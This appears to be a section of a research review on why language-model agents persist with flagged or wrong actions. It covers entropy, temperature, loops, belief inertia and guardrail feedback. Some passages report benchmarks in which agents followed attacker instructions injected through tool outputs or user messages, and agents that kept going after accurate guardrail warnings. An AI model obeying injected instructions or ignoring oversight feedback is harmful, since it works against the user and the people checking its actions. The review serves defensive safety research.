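How strongly even an ideal reasoner resists new evidence depends on more than its current probabilities. If someone knows only the results of a coin's past tosses, and initially considered every bias equally likely, the right probability of heads on the next toss after k heads in n tosses is (k + 1)/(n + 2). One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give 0.50, which is the maximum-entropy probability for two outcomes. One more head raises the first estimate to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51.

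A more concentrated prediction can be easier to move. Eight heads in eight tosses give an estimated probability of heads of 0.90, while 32 heads in 64 give 0.50. If 16 more tosses include only four heads, the estimates fall to 0.50 and 0.45 respectively. The same new evidence shifts the log-odds by 2.2 nats in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used this coin problem to test language models. They distinguish the content of a belief, meaning what it currently predicts, from its weight, meaning how many new observations it is worth. They gave nine open-weight models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, evidence about a coin in various forms. They then added the same new tosses, usually 16, and calculated the weight as

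w = m × a/S,

where m is the number of new tosses, a is the effect of the old proportion of heads on the final answer, and S is the effect of the new proportion. For an ideal reasoner, w equals the number of old tosses.

How much weight the models gave the evidence depended heavily on how it was written. One version listed all 64 old tosses, and another summarised them in a sentence with the number of heads and tails. Li and colleagues picked cases where the two versions led a model to nearly the same estimate, then added the same 16 new tosses to both. In four of the six models tested this way, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the full list. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after the list as after the summary, and in Qwen3-32B it moved about as far after either.

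Across all nine models, the 64 tosses had as much weight as 20 to 53 new ones when presented as a list, and as much as 9 to 151 when presented as a summary. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. The weight also depended on the wording of the question. For Qwen3.5-397B, the summary had as much weight as 9 new tosses when the model was asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred, and as much as 25 when it was asked for the probability of heads on the next toss.

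Layout had an even stronger effect in Llama-3.1-8B. Its prediction of the next toss responded to the new tosses when they appeared on a separate line with their own label, but not at all when they continued on the same line as the old list. Similarly, where a harness places feedback might affect how well the feedback works.

Li and colleagues also set a model's answer directly by steering its activations at the end of a list of tosses. In two models with 8 billion parameters, the steered answer matched the answer that a different list would have produced. After 16 new tosses, the models kept at most 12% and 24% of the steered change, compared with 42% and 43% of the difference in answers produced by real lists. Unrelated text of the same length left the steered answer in place. So new evidence changed two nearly identical predictions from the same model at very different rates.

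Li and colleagues propose that the models keep no running count of their evidence and recover its weight each time by rereading the text. Reasoning before answering largely solved the problem. Three models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses were listed or summarized. The models followed their written totals even when they had miscounted. Among leading proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list.

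The two studies are compatible. Bigelow and colleagues kept the form of the evidence the same and found that its effects added up predictably, while Li and colleagues varied the form and found that the evidence's effect changed with it. An agent receives error messages, warnings and user remarks in different places and wordings, so its starting log-odds are likely to be a poor guide to its response unless the form of the feedback stays the same. Coin tosses are much simpler than tool calls, though, and no one in these experiments told a model that its action was wrong.

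### What temperature changes

Temperature divides the log-odds by T, including any change from the feedback. The log-odds after feedback are therefore (L − s)/T, which has the same sign at every temperature. If the original action is still more likely after the feedback, it stays more likely however high the temperature is.

Concentration alone therefore need not make an agent resistant. Lowering T from 1 to 0.5 raises a probability from 0.70 to 0.84, but it also doubles the effect of the feedback from 3 nats to 6, so the agent still switches. A model whose scores are all twice as large as another's will look more confident but prefer the same action after the same feedback.

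When an agent samples its actions, a higher temperature does make it repeat a flagged action less often. It also makes an agent that has accepted the correction return to its mistake more often:

| Probability of A before feedback | After feedback, T = 1 | After feedback, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that, for a single choice, raising the temperature increases entropy without changing the ranking of the options. It also proves that the resulting distribution is the closest to the original of all distributions with the same entropy. A higher temperature makes the choice more random, but it adds no information about which alternatives are better.

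Raising the temperature has a serious weakness when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose the original action has a probability of 0.90, the right one 0.05, and 50 other wrong actions 0.001 each. Raising the temperature to 2 cuts the original action's probability to 0.34. The right action rises only from 0.05 to 0.08, while the 50 other wrong actions rise from 0.05 to 0.57 in total. Jiang and colleagues had the same problem when they raised the temperature with each attempt.

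When outputs have many tokens, raising the temperature can even reduce variety, as Mattei and Loureiro point out. For example, an agent's first token might determine whether it searches, with a probability of 0.9, or stops. If it searches, it chooses among 1,000 equally likely queries. Doubling the temperature keeps the queries equally likely but lowers the probability of searching to 0.75. The agent therefore stops more often, and the entropy over complete outputs falls from 6.5 to 5.7 nats.

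### Does added randomness help agents?

In an early experiment, raising the temperature did little even to vary an agent's actions. *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare, 2024) describes how Mixtral-8x7B chose repeatedly between two buttons that gave noisy rewards. The agent usually settled on one after a few presses, even when both had the same average reward. When the averages were 99 and 101, with a standard deviation of 10, it often settled on the worse button. Raising the temperature had almost no effect on action entropy until the outputs became too garbled to contain a valid choice.

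The agent wrote a short thought before each choice, which helps explain the result. Rahn and colleagues stopped the agent after each token of a thought and sampled 20 ways of finishing it. At step 4 of an example run, individual words in the thought still affected which button the agent chose, but by step 17 they no longer did. Temperature could vary the wording of the thought, but the agent still chose the same button.

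Rahn and colleagues then steered the model by adding a vector to its activations while the agent wrote. The vector was an average of the activations recorded just before each decision, with more weight given to decisions with high action entropy. Steering raised action entropy far more than raising the temperature did, and the agent's thoughts mentioned uncertainty and variance more often. A vector with the same numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the increase was not due to merely disturbing the model. The experiment showed that steering can make an agent explore, but it did not test whether the agent would then accept an explicit correction.

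#### Information that the agent does not use

More recent agents can also fail to act on what they read, and randomness does not seem to fix this. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put a complete solution to each task in a file called `solution.sh` in the agent's working directory. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b came across the file in 81% of its runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, but opened or ran it in only 37%. The rate barely changed across five temperatures from 0 to 1.

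A prompt to reflect worked better. When the file first appeared, the harness added a message asking the agent whether anything it had observed could be relevant to the task. The share of runs in which the agent used the file rose to 53%, and its success rate rose from 56% to 60%. When directly instructed to find and run the file, the agent used it in 95% of runs. An unexpected opportunity like this file differs from a correction, but both require the agent to change its plan because of new text in its context. In this experiment, the wording of that text mattered much more than the temperature.

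#### Loops

Randomness has had more success against loops. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues studied agents that repeat the same or an equivalent action without making progress. They calculated action entropy from the token probabilities and found that it began to drift from its normal course tens to hundreds of turns before a loop started, which makes early warning possible. Their monitor compares the entropies of recent actions with those from runs that did not loop, using the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to be lower than in another.

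Duan and colleagues tried two ways of preventing loops. One was adaptive temperature, which adjusts the randomness during the run, and the other was to replace the agent's history with a summary. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended up in a loop:

| Model | No intervention | Adaptive temperature | Summarised history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

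Adaptive temperature prevented about 14% of the loops in the smaller model and 40% in the larger one. Summarising prevented somewhat fewer but better preserved the accuracy of strong models.

The fall in entropy is a useful warning of loops, but it may not cause them, since a repetitive history could produce both. Summarising that history reduced loops without making the sampling any more random. Summarising may have side effects, since Li and colleagues found that a summary can make a model more or less responsive to new evidence than the full record does. Looping is also broader than feedback resistance, because an agent can repeat itself without anyone telling it that it is wrong.

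A model can loop even when its output entropy is high. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to find its way through a graph. At one junction it could return to the start or take one of five paths, only one of which led to the goal. The training examples took the correct path 70% of the time and returned to the start 30% of the time. A model that cannot tell the paths apart splits the 70% evenly, giving each path 14%. Returning to the start is then the most likely single option, so a model that decodes greedily chooses it again and again. The entropy of this choice is 1.74 nats, close to the maximum of 1.79 for six options.

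The trained model did loop in this way at low temperatures, and higher temperatures largely stopped the looping. But the model still had not learned which path was right. In a version whose training examples included some wrong turns, its responses at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 tokens, 2.74 times as long as those of a model that had learned the task perfectly. It reached the goal 72% of the time, while a perfect learner almost always did. Pipis and colleagues conclude that raising the temperature is a stopgap when a model has learned the task with large errors. In another version of the task, where those errors were small, temperature 1 brought the responses down to about the ideal length.

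#### Varied actions and appropriate actions

An agent can act more variably without becoming more responsive to reasons. Jia compared a high-temperature agent with a structured agent that had records of its reasons, memories, vetoes and earlier commitments. In all seven datasets, the high-temperature agent had higher action entropy, but the structured agent was better at changing its action when Jia changed the information that should have determined it.

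The comparison does not isolate the effect of randomness, because the high-temperature agent also lacked the structured agent's records. Jia looked for settings that would give the two agents similar entropy, but even the closest was far off. A smaller test with Qwen2.5-1.5B did match entropy, to within 0.02 bits. The model was right 90% of the time with the decisive information and 32.5% without it, so entropy in this test did not indicate whether the actions suited the situation.

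In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues describe a similar problem in agents trained by reinforcement learning. They found models whose entropy stayed stable while their reasoning followed fixed templates that had little to do with the input. Entropy didn't reveal this because it measures how much a model's reasoning varies for one input, not whether the reasoning changes when the input does. An agent could likewise choose evenly among the same five actions before and after a warning. Its entropy would be high, but the warning would have had no effect. Researchers have to compare the agent's distributions with and without the feedback to detect a response.

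#### Randomness combined with selection

Randomness is more useful when something can pick out the good actions. *Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026) describes an agent for physical tasks that generates several candidate actions and has an internal reflection model compare them. Its score was 52.6% at temperature 0 and 60.0% at 1.25, but fell sharply at 1.75 and above. The reflection model had few real alternatives to compare at temperature 0, and at very high temperatures most candidates were incoherent or physically impossible.

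Drawing many samples at several temperatures can also help, since a model can solve different hard problems at different temperatures, according to *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025). In the earlier example with 50 other wrong actions, the chance that 25 draws include the right action rises from 72% at temperature 1 to 88% at temperature 2. But the right action still makes up only about 8% of the draws at temperature 2, so the agent needs a reliable way to recognise it. A simple start is to filter out answers already known to be wrong, as Jiang and colleagues did.

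## How does an agent's output distribution change when its action is flagged?

A guardrail's warning can change which action an agent prefers, whereas a higher temperature cannot. Output entropy rose in one experiment where feedback made agents safer and fell in another where feedback improved a model's choices, so a rise in entropy is a poor sign of whether an agent has accepted a correction. TRIAD, the study best placed to test whether low entropy predicts resistance, did not measure entropy.

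### Feedback before a tool call runs

Mou and colleagues built ToolSafe, which uses a guardrail model called TS-Guard to check each tool call before it runs. TS-Guard reads the user's request, the transcript and the proposed call. It writes a brief analysis, then judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call is connected to an attack, and whether the call is safe, unsafe or somewhere in between. If the call looks unsafe, a procedure called TS-Flow adds this output to the agent's context and the agent reasons again.

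TS-Guard was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for an answer that got all three judgements right and 1/3 less for each mistake. The guardrail therefore had to learn what made a call dangerous as well as whether it was dangerous.

Mou and colleagues compared this feedback with LlamaFirewall, a system that ends the run when it detects an attack. They used TS-Guard as a detector in both, though LlamaFirewall also has a separate input filter. The table gives percentages for an agent running on Qwen2.5-14B:

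| Test | No guardrail | Run ended | Feedback given |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | 17.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| AgentDojo: user tasks completed | 42.6 | 36.5 | 42.7 |
| Agent Security Bench, attack in the user's message: attacks that succeeded | 95.3 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| Same test: user tasks completed | 18.8 | 4.0 | 30.0 |
| Agent Security Bench, attack in a tool's output: attacks that succeeded | 86.5 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
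| Same test: user tasks completed | 52.3 | 50.0 | 58.1 |
| AgentHarm: harmful requests refused | 42.0 | 97.2 | 95.5 |

Feedback prevented nearly as many attacks as ending the run did, and the agent completed more of its users' tasks. So in many cases, the agent dropped the flagged call and made a useful one instead.

The explanation made a difference here, as it did against prompt injection. The agent refused 42% of harmful user requests without a guardrail, 80% with only the safety rating, and 95% with TS-Guard's full output.

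#### What the entropy curves show

Mou and colleagues found that their agent's token entropy fell steadily during a run without a guardrail. With TS-Flow, it rose when feedback arrived at a risky step. They conclude that feedback keeps the agent uncertain in dangerous situations, which encourages it to look for safer actions.

The curves fit that explanation, but they would probably look similar even if uncertainty played no part. A reply to a warning is less predictable than another routine tool call, so token entropy could rise even if the agent were already certain to drop the flagged call. Without a guardrail, entropy may fall because the growing transcript makes the format and wording of the next step easier to predict, not because the agent is becoming surer of a harmful action.

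The experiment also does not separate the effect of higher entropy from the effect of telling the agent what was wrong, and that information alone could explain the improvement in safety. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that agents sometimes fail to take the feedback fully into account, but the curves do not show whether entropy stayed low in those cases.

### An agent that must revise or refuse

Sun and colleagues designed TRIAD so that an agent cannot simply go ahead with a flagged action. Each of the three answers from their guardrail, Tri-Guard, has a different effect:

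- "Proceed" lets the call run.
- "Update" adds the guardrail's feedback to the agent's context and asks for a new plan, which the guardrail checks in turn.
- "Refuse" tells the agent to call no tools and explain why it can't help.

The feedback covers the user's original goal, the agent's reasoning, the likely effect of the call, whether the call serves the goal, and any security problem. The accompanying instructions tell the agent to treat this feedback as authoritative. An agent gets up to three updates at each step. If it uses them up, the run ends without executing the flagged call.

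#### How often agents kept a flagged plan

Tri-Guard made 1,885 update decisions in one set of runs. Of these, 93.4% led to "proceed" or "refuse" after one revision and another 4.1% after two. Only 2.5%, or about 47 cases, reached the revision limit.

These figures do not measure how often agents persist with a flagged call, however. If an agent repeated its flagged call, the case would count as settled whether the guardrail then refused the call or allowed it. An agent that reached the limit might have proposed three different bad plans.

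Task completion is better evidence that agents changed course. A guardrail can stop an attack just by blocking calls, but the user's task gets done only if the agent chooses the right ones. The table gives percentages for four agents when the attack was in a tool's output:

| Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded, no guardrail | Attacks that succeeded, TRIAD | Tasks completed, no guardrail | Tasks completed, TRIAD |
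|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 99.5 | 6.1 | 1.6 | 61.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7 | 6.1 | 36.4 | 81.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.2 | 7.7 | 57.7 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27.4 | 11.4 | 70.4 | 72.8 |

Without a guardrail, Qwen3-32B followed the attacker's instruction in almost every run. With TRIAD, it completed the user's task in 62% of runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the attacker much more often than GPT-5.1, but completed more tasks once it had feedback. So an agent that consistently makes the same mistake may still be easy to correct.

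A run counted as a successful attack if the agent used the attacker's tool at any of up to five steps, so even a 99.5% success rate across runs does not show that the agent had low output entropy at each step.

TRIAD provides no direct evidence on whether low entropy predicts resistance, because Sun and colleagues did not measure the agents' entropy or compare how often confident and unconfident agents kept a flagged action. The only confidence score in their method is GPT-5.4's, and that model wrote the examples used to train the guardrail. TRIAD's design would suit such a test, since each update produces a flagged plan, feedback and a new plan.

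#### The same agent with different feedback

Sun and colleagues tested several guardrails in TRIAD's loop, keeping Qwen3-32B as the agent, and found that the choice of guardrail had a large effect. With TS-Guard, attacks in tool outputs succeeded only 4.2% of the time, but the agent refused in 94.6% of runs and completed 0.6% of the users' tasks. With Qwen3.5-9B as the guardrail, the agent refused in 88.7% of runs and completed 4.8% of tasks. With Tri-Guard, which they had trained from Qwen3.5-9B, the agent refused in 13.9% of runs and completed 61.6% of tasks.

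All three guardrails steered the agent away from the attacker's action, but only Tri-Guard usually steered it back to the user's task. The agent's output distribution before the feedback was the same in each case, so its initial entropy cannot explain the difference.

The completion rate with TS-Guard was very low, whereas Mou and colleagues reported 58% for ToolSafe. When Sun and colleagues ran ToolSafe itself with Qwen3-32B, the agent completed 16% of tasks. Sun and colleagues used a different agent from Mou and colleagues, and counted a task as completed only if the agent made all the required calls in the right order. How much a given kind of feedback helps may depend heavily on the agent and on how completion is measured.

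Agents were much more persistent with weaker guardrails. Sun and colleagues fed the outputs of four existing guardrails back to the agent. Attacks succeeded 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 87% without a guardrail, and the agent completed no more than 6% of its tasks. Some attacks succeeded because the guardrail missed them, but most of the attacks it detected also succeeded. Agents therefore often persist after an accurate warning, though this does not show that low entropy is the reason.

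### Entropy after tool errors

In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how entropy changes after a tool returns an error. They trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on AppWorld, a set of tasks that involve operating several simulated apps. One training method, GRPO, rewarded only the final outcome. Their own method, ProCredit, also rewarded each turn that brought the task closer to completion.

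Token entropy was calculated at temperature 1 over the first 120 tokens the agent wrote after each tool result. The comparison is between turns after an error and ordinary turns from the same run, which had no error and no change in progress. This is better controlled than comparing separate runs, because the task and the agent are the same.

Entropy was higher after errors, especially at the start of the response. For the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, the results were:

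| Training | Extra entropy after an error, first 20 tokens (nats) | AppWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.235 | 17.8% |
| GRPO | 0.129 | 66.3% |
| ProCredit | 0.245 | 71.5% |

The untrained model had nearly the same rise in entropy as the best model but completed a quarter as many tasks. GRPO roughly halved the rise, yet the model's completion rate almost quadrupled. So becoming less certain after an error isn't enough to make an agent competent. The completion rates cover whole tasks, though, and don't measure how often the agent repaired a particular failed call.

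The rise in entropy also faded as the agent wrote. In the 9-billion-parameter model trained with ProCredit, entropy after errors started higher than on ordinary turns but was 0.008 nats lower between tokens 61 and 120. With GRPO, it was still 0.065 nats higher over the same tokens. In the largest model, ProCredit reduced the difference over these later tokens from 0.080 to 0.017 nats. An average over the whole response would hide this pattern. The agent may first consider several explanations for the error and then settle on one.

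Entropy did not rise after every kind of feedback. After turns that made progress, the smallest model's entropy in the middle of the response was lower than on ordinary turns, by 0.093 nats with ProCredit and 0.025 nats with GRPO.

Ma and colleagues included only responses of at least 120 tokens, so their measurements may leave out some of the clearest cases of persistence. An agent that immediately repeats a short failed call, as Gumaan's did, would usually write less than that.

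### When feedback lowers entropy

Li (2026) found in *Constrained Path Reasoning* that feedback made GPT-5.5 more certain and improved its choices. The model had to find values for two to four variables that would minimise an objective function while satisfying a set of quadratic constraints. It had already written each problem as a formal program and chosen an easier approximation to solve. The solution to this approximation often broke the original constraints or left the objective too high.

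The model then chose among four actions:

- keep or repair the current solution
- switch to another approximation
- go back and solve the original program
- abstain

Li asked the model for this choice twice in each of 60 cases, once without feedback and once with it. The feedback stated whether the solver had run successfully, how badly the solution broke the constraints, and how far its cost was above a known lower limit. The model made the second choice in a separate request, without seeing the first, so the experiment measures the effect of new information without the influence of an earlier choice.

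The model named an action and gave a probability for each option. The entropy of these stated probabilities fell from 1.092 to 0.679 nats with feedback. Stated probabilities may differ from how often the model would actually pick each option. The model changed its choice in 16 cases. Eleven of these changes turned an unusable result into a usable one, and the other five made no difference.

Most of the errors remained, however. The number of usable results rose from 11 to 22 of 60, whereas always solving the original program would have produced 54. Feedback thus led the model to improve on its first choice in only 11 of the 43 cases where it could have. A simple rule that used only the numbers in the feedback also reached 54, so the feedback contained enough information. The model used that information poorly, even as it reported being more certain.

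Entropy was a poor guide in individual cases too. In 28 of the 60 pairs, it fell while the model moved probability away from the usable actions. In 6 pairs, it rose while the model moved probability towards them.

A fall in entropy can be misleading. In a smaller experiment, Li gave the model a solution from a different run, along with its test results, and let the model keep or revise it. Across six problems, with six attempts at each, the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.51 nats. The share of answers that satisfied the constraints rose from 33% to 86%, but the share that also came close to the best known cost fell from 31% to 3%. With only six problems these numbers are rough, but they show that extra context can narrow a model's answers to ones that are valid but poor.

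### Why entropy can move either way

The log-odds argument explains why a correction need not raise entropy. With two possible actions, entropy rises as feedback brings their probabilities closer together. It peaks at 0.69 nats, when the shift s equals the flagged action's starting log-odds L, then falls as the alternative becomes more likely. Entropy ends higher than it started only if s is between zero and 2L.

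The same feedback can therefore raise one agent's entropy and lower another's, as happens in the earlier example of a 3-nat shift:

| Probability of the flagged action before | Entropy before (nats) | Probability after | Entropy after (nats) | Greedy choice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.33 | the alternative |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.83 | 0.45 | the flagged action |
| 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.98 | 0.10 | the flagged action |

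If the alternative is right, only the agent whose entropy falls corrects itself. The other two become less certain but keep the flagged action. An observer who took rising entropy as a sign of correction would misjudge all three.

A confident agent can also switch to the correct action without any change in entropy. For example, the agent that had put nearly all its probability on deleting a file moved nearly all of it to archiving the file.

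A rise in entropy is also not enough to ensure that the agent picks the right action, particularly when there are many possible actions. Suppose a warning reduces the probability of the flagged action from 0.99 to 0.10 and spreads the rest equally over nine alternatives. Entropy rises to 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten actions. If only one alternative is right, the agent chooses it 10% of the time.

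Changes in entropy are also hard to interpret when an agent starts out nearly certain, like the one in Xu and colleagues' help desk. Its entropy can hardly fall, so a change in the tool's response will tend to raise it whether or not the agent responds sensibly.

The agent's preferred action is more informative than the entropy of its output distribution. Xu and colleagues' agent often preferred to retry a failed lookup. Retrying helps only if the fault is temporary, but the entropy is the same either way. Researchers should therefore track the probabilities of the flagged action and the right action separately.

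### Testing whether entropy causes resistance

Feedback changes an agent's information and its entropy together, so researchers would have to vary one while holding the other fixed.

Researchers could start with decisions for which the right action is known and replay each one with the same transcript, proposed action and feedback. A control version would replace the feedback with neutral text of similar length, since any new text can change the entropy of what follows.

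Researchers would then need versions of the agent that differ in how concentrated their choices are. Changing the temperature would not be enough, because the agent would still prefer the same action after the feedback. They could instead steer the model's activations, as Rahn and colleagues did, with a shuffled steering vector as a control, or train versions of one model that are equally accurate but differ in action entropy. In either case, before giving any feedback, they would have to check that entropy had changed and that the agent still preferred the same action.

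The main result would be the shift s, which is how much feedback lowers the log-odds of the flagged action relative to the right one. If s were about the same in every version, concentrated agents would resist only because their log-odds started higher. If s were smaller in the concentrated versions, concentration would also make the feedback less effective. Counting repeated actions could not distinguish these explanations, because a more concentrated agent repeats itself more often under both. The test should also include right actions that the guardrail flags by mistake.

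Another experiment could test Mou and colleagues' suggestion that feedback works by raising entropy. Researchers would give the agent its usual feedback, stop its entropy from rising by steering it towards lower entropy while it reasons about what to do, and count how often it still found the right action. They would intervene during the reasoning because that is probably where the rise matters, if it matters at all. Sharpening the distribution only at the final choice would not test the suggestion, because a greedy agent would still take the same action. If the steered agent found the right action as often as before, the rise in entropy would be a by-product of the correction and not its cause.

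## Does the agent fail to believe the feedback, or fail to act on it?

Agents fail in both ways. In a simulated household, agents kept beliefs that their latest observation had contradicted. In other tests, models answered questions about the situation correctly but still chose the wrong action. Restating the facts can correct a false belief, but it helps much less when the agent already has the facts right.

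An agent's "belief" here means what the model would answer if asked about a fact at that point in the run. Suppose an agent tries to read a file, gets a file-not-found error, and repeats the call. If the model would still answer that the file exists, its belief has not changed. If it would answer that the file is missing, its belief changed but its action did not. The two calls alone don't show which failure occurred. Asking the model whether it understood the feedback doesn't settle this either, since the solvers that Jiang and colleagues tested nearly always said yes and then often failed to use it.

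Both patterns appear in logs of real runs. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on as before. These counts are only a rough guide to beliefs, because what an agent mentions can differ from what it registers or uses. They also leave out successful runs, where agents may have used such evidence well.

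### When the belief stays wrong

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong et al., 2026) studied false beliefs in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household. In a typical error, the agent reads that a knife is on the countertop, then reasons that it still has to find one and keeps searching. Ignoring observations in this way was a predominant failure in unsuccessful runs, whether the agents had only been prompted or had also been trained by imitation or reinforcement learning.

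To measure a belief, the researchers added a yes-or-no question to the transcript, such as whether the key is in the box. They read the scores ℓ that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next token, and corrected for the model's general leaning on that question:

A = y × [(ℓ_yes − ℓ_no with the transcript) − (ℓ_yes − ℓ_no without it)].

Here y is +1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no. The difference between the two scores is the log-odds of "yes" against "no", so A is the number of nats by which the transcript moves the model towards the truth. A negative value counts as a false belief. This is slightly too strict, because a model that leans towards a true "yes" by 3 nats without the transcript and by 2 nats with it gets a value of −1 but would still answer correctly. In a check on 100 sampled cases, though, the probe's answer agreed with what the agent wrote next 96% of the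 time when the agent's next thought implied "no" and 92% of the time when it implied "yes".

Wang, Leong and colleagues then collected 100 cases in which an agent neglected a new observation in its reasoning, and probed the relevant belief at three moments. The value was near zero before the agent acted. It was strongly negative after the agent acted but before it saw the result, so the agent had already formed a firm, false expectation. After the result entered the context, the value rose only slightly and stayed negative. The researchers call this belief inertia. The pattern was the same in agents trained by imitating expert runs and those trained by reinforcement learning, so rewarding success had not removed the problem.

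Belief inertia persisted in 95% of the cases when the researchers cut the history to the last two turns, which still included the contradicting observation. A long transcript was therefore not the main cause.

To test whether correcting the belief would help, they also added a description of the household's true state to the transcript. The probed beliefs became correct, and both kinds of agent completed markedly more of their tasks. That supports the diagnosis for these cases, although the full description may also have included useful information besides the fact the agent had neglected.

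The researchers chose the 100 cases because the agent's reasoning ignored the observation, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often belief inertia explains a wrong action. They would have excluded a case in which the agent wrote "the knife is on the countertop" and then searched elsewhere.

### Making the agent write down its beliefs

The proposed remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update (EVU), makes the agent keep a short written account of its situation. At every step, the agent writes what it expected its last action to do, compares this with the actual result, revises the account, and uses the revised version to choose its next action. In the published formula and prompts, the model can already see the result when it writes its expectation, so the expectation is not a true prediction. Writing the expectation may mainly serve to make the model state any mismatch.

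The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed in settings they had not seen in training, first without EVU and then with it. VirtualHome simulates household activities, and ScienceWorld simulates school science experiments.

| Model and method | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted with ReAct | 47.6 → 49.8 | 12.8 → 13.6 | 57.8 → 60.9 |
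| Qwen2.5-3B, imitation | 50.7 → 56.7 | 20.0 → 34.4 | 13.7 → 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 70.8 → 79.1 | 24.8 → 36.0 | 52.8 → 70.8 |

Across all the comparisons, EVU added about 10 points for a small model trained to use it and about 3 points for DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model that was only prompted to use it. It is unclear how much a current frontier model would gain.

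Neither extra reasoning nor a shorter context fully explains the improvement. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek completed 49.8% of tasks with EVU and 46.3% when told to reflect several times, which took slightly more tokens. On unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks, EVU reached 70.8%, against 64.9% for MEM1, which compresses the history without the comparison step.

Wang, Leong and colleagues also probed beliefs at each EVU step for the neglected observations. The values turned positive at the comparison step and rose most after the agent rewrote its account. By then, the probe was measuring belief in something the model had just written, so a high value was expected. The completion rates are better evidence that the method works.

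### When the facts are right and the action is wrong

Models can work out what to do and then not do it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), Gemma2 27B chose among buttons with uncertain rewards, using a standard rule for balancing exploration against known rewards to score each one. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. Even in those cases, it picked the best button it had already tried nearly three times as often as the one with the highest calculated score.

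In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's beliefs and choices while it reasoned. The model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-20b, had to pick up a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text. It reasoned for a median of 1,480 tokens before each move. The researchers cut this reasoning off at many points, forced the model to choose among the four moves, and recorded the probability of each. In separate requests, they asked the model six questions: whether there was a wall on each of the agent's four sides, whether the agent had the key, and whether the door was open.

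In the 46 decisions with these reports, the model's preferred move changed 682 times. One or more of the six answers became right or wrong at the same moment in only 14 of those cases (2.1%). The average error in the answers changed by 0.0005, indistinguishable from zero. The model switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases all six answers were right throughout. In three other decisions, the model correctly reported a wall and then moved into it.

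The three collisions are clear failures to act on a known fact. The 682 changes are harder to interpret, because the best move depends on the route to the key, the door and the goal as well as on the six facts. A model can therefore change its move after replanning, without learning anything new about the walls beside it. In the other 95 switches to a worse move, at least one answer was wrong before or after the switch, so a false belief may have contributed.

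This part of the experiment also didn't include corrective feedback. The model received the current grid at each step but none of its earlier moves, so its input didn't show when it had just walked into a wall. The result shows that a model's action can change without a change in the facts it reports, but not what a model does when someone tells it that its action was wrong.

#### Facts that determine the action

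Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, came closer to isolating the failure to act. They gave 18 systems a goal, a transcript and a list of possible actions, then asked for the next action and for facts such as whether the last action had succeeded. The systems answered each question independently. Most were fast models that pick an option without writing reasoning, and GPT-6.1, a reasoning model, served as a reference. Among the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of the wrong actions came in situations where the system answered every factual question correctly.

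Because the questions might still have missed a fact that mattered, Li, Krishnan and Padman built 1,200 situations in which four facts and a short list of rules fully determined the right action. A fast model called JEV could find the facts and apply the rules, but often failed to do both at once. It answered the factual questions almost perfectly, and it chose the right action every time when it received only the facts and the rules. When it had to work from the transcript, it was right only 79% of the time.

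GPT-6.1 was right 93% of the time from the transcript. Its 86 errors were different, because it had answered all four factual questions correctly in only 26 of them. A model that reasons before it acts may therefore fail less often at combining facts, so that misread facts account for a larger share of its errors.

In one test that resembles a correction, the researchers changed a single field in a customer's record so that company policy required a different tool call. JEV and three other models answered every question about the changed records correctly, but they changed the call in only 22% to 57% of cases. The most responsive model, Eikos-27B, changed it in 72%. This is good evidence that a model can use new information when answering questions but fail to act on it. But the context didn't include an earlier choice by the model, so the test doesn't measure whether models persist after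 criticism.

### A sentence that contradicts the preferred move

In a further experiment, Okcu and colleagues did contradict the model. They cut off its reasoning and added a sentence in the model's own voice, saying that it should check again and that a different move was correct. That move was always the model's second choice.

How often the model switched depended on its confidence before the sentence, measured as the probability of the move it would eventually have made:

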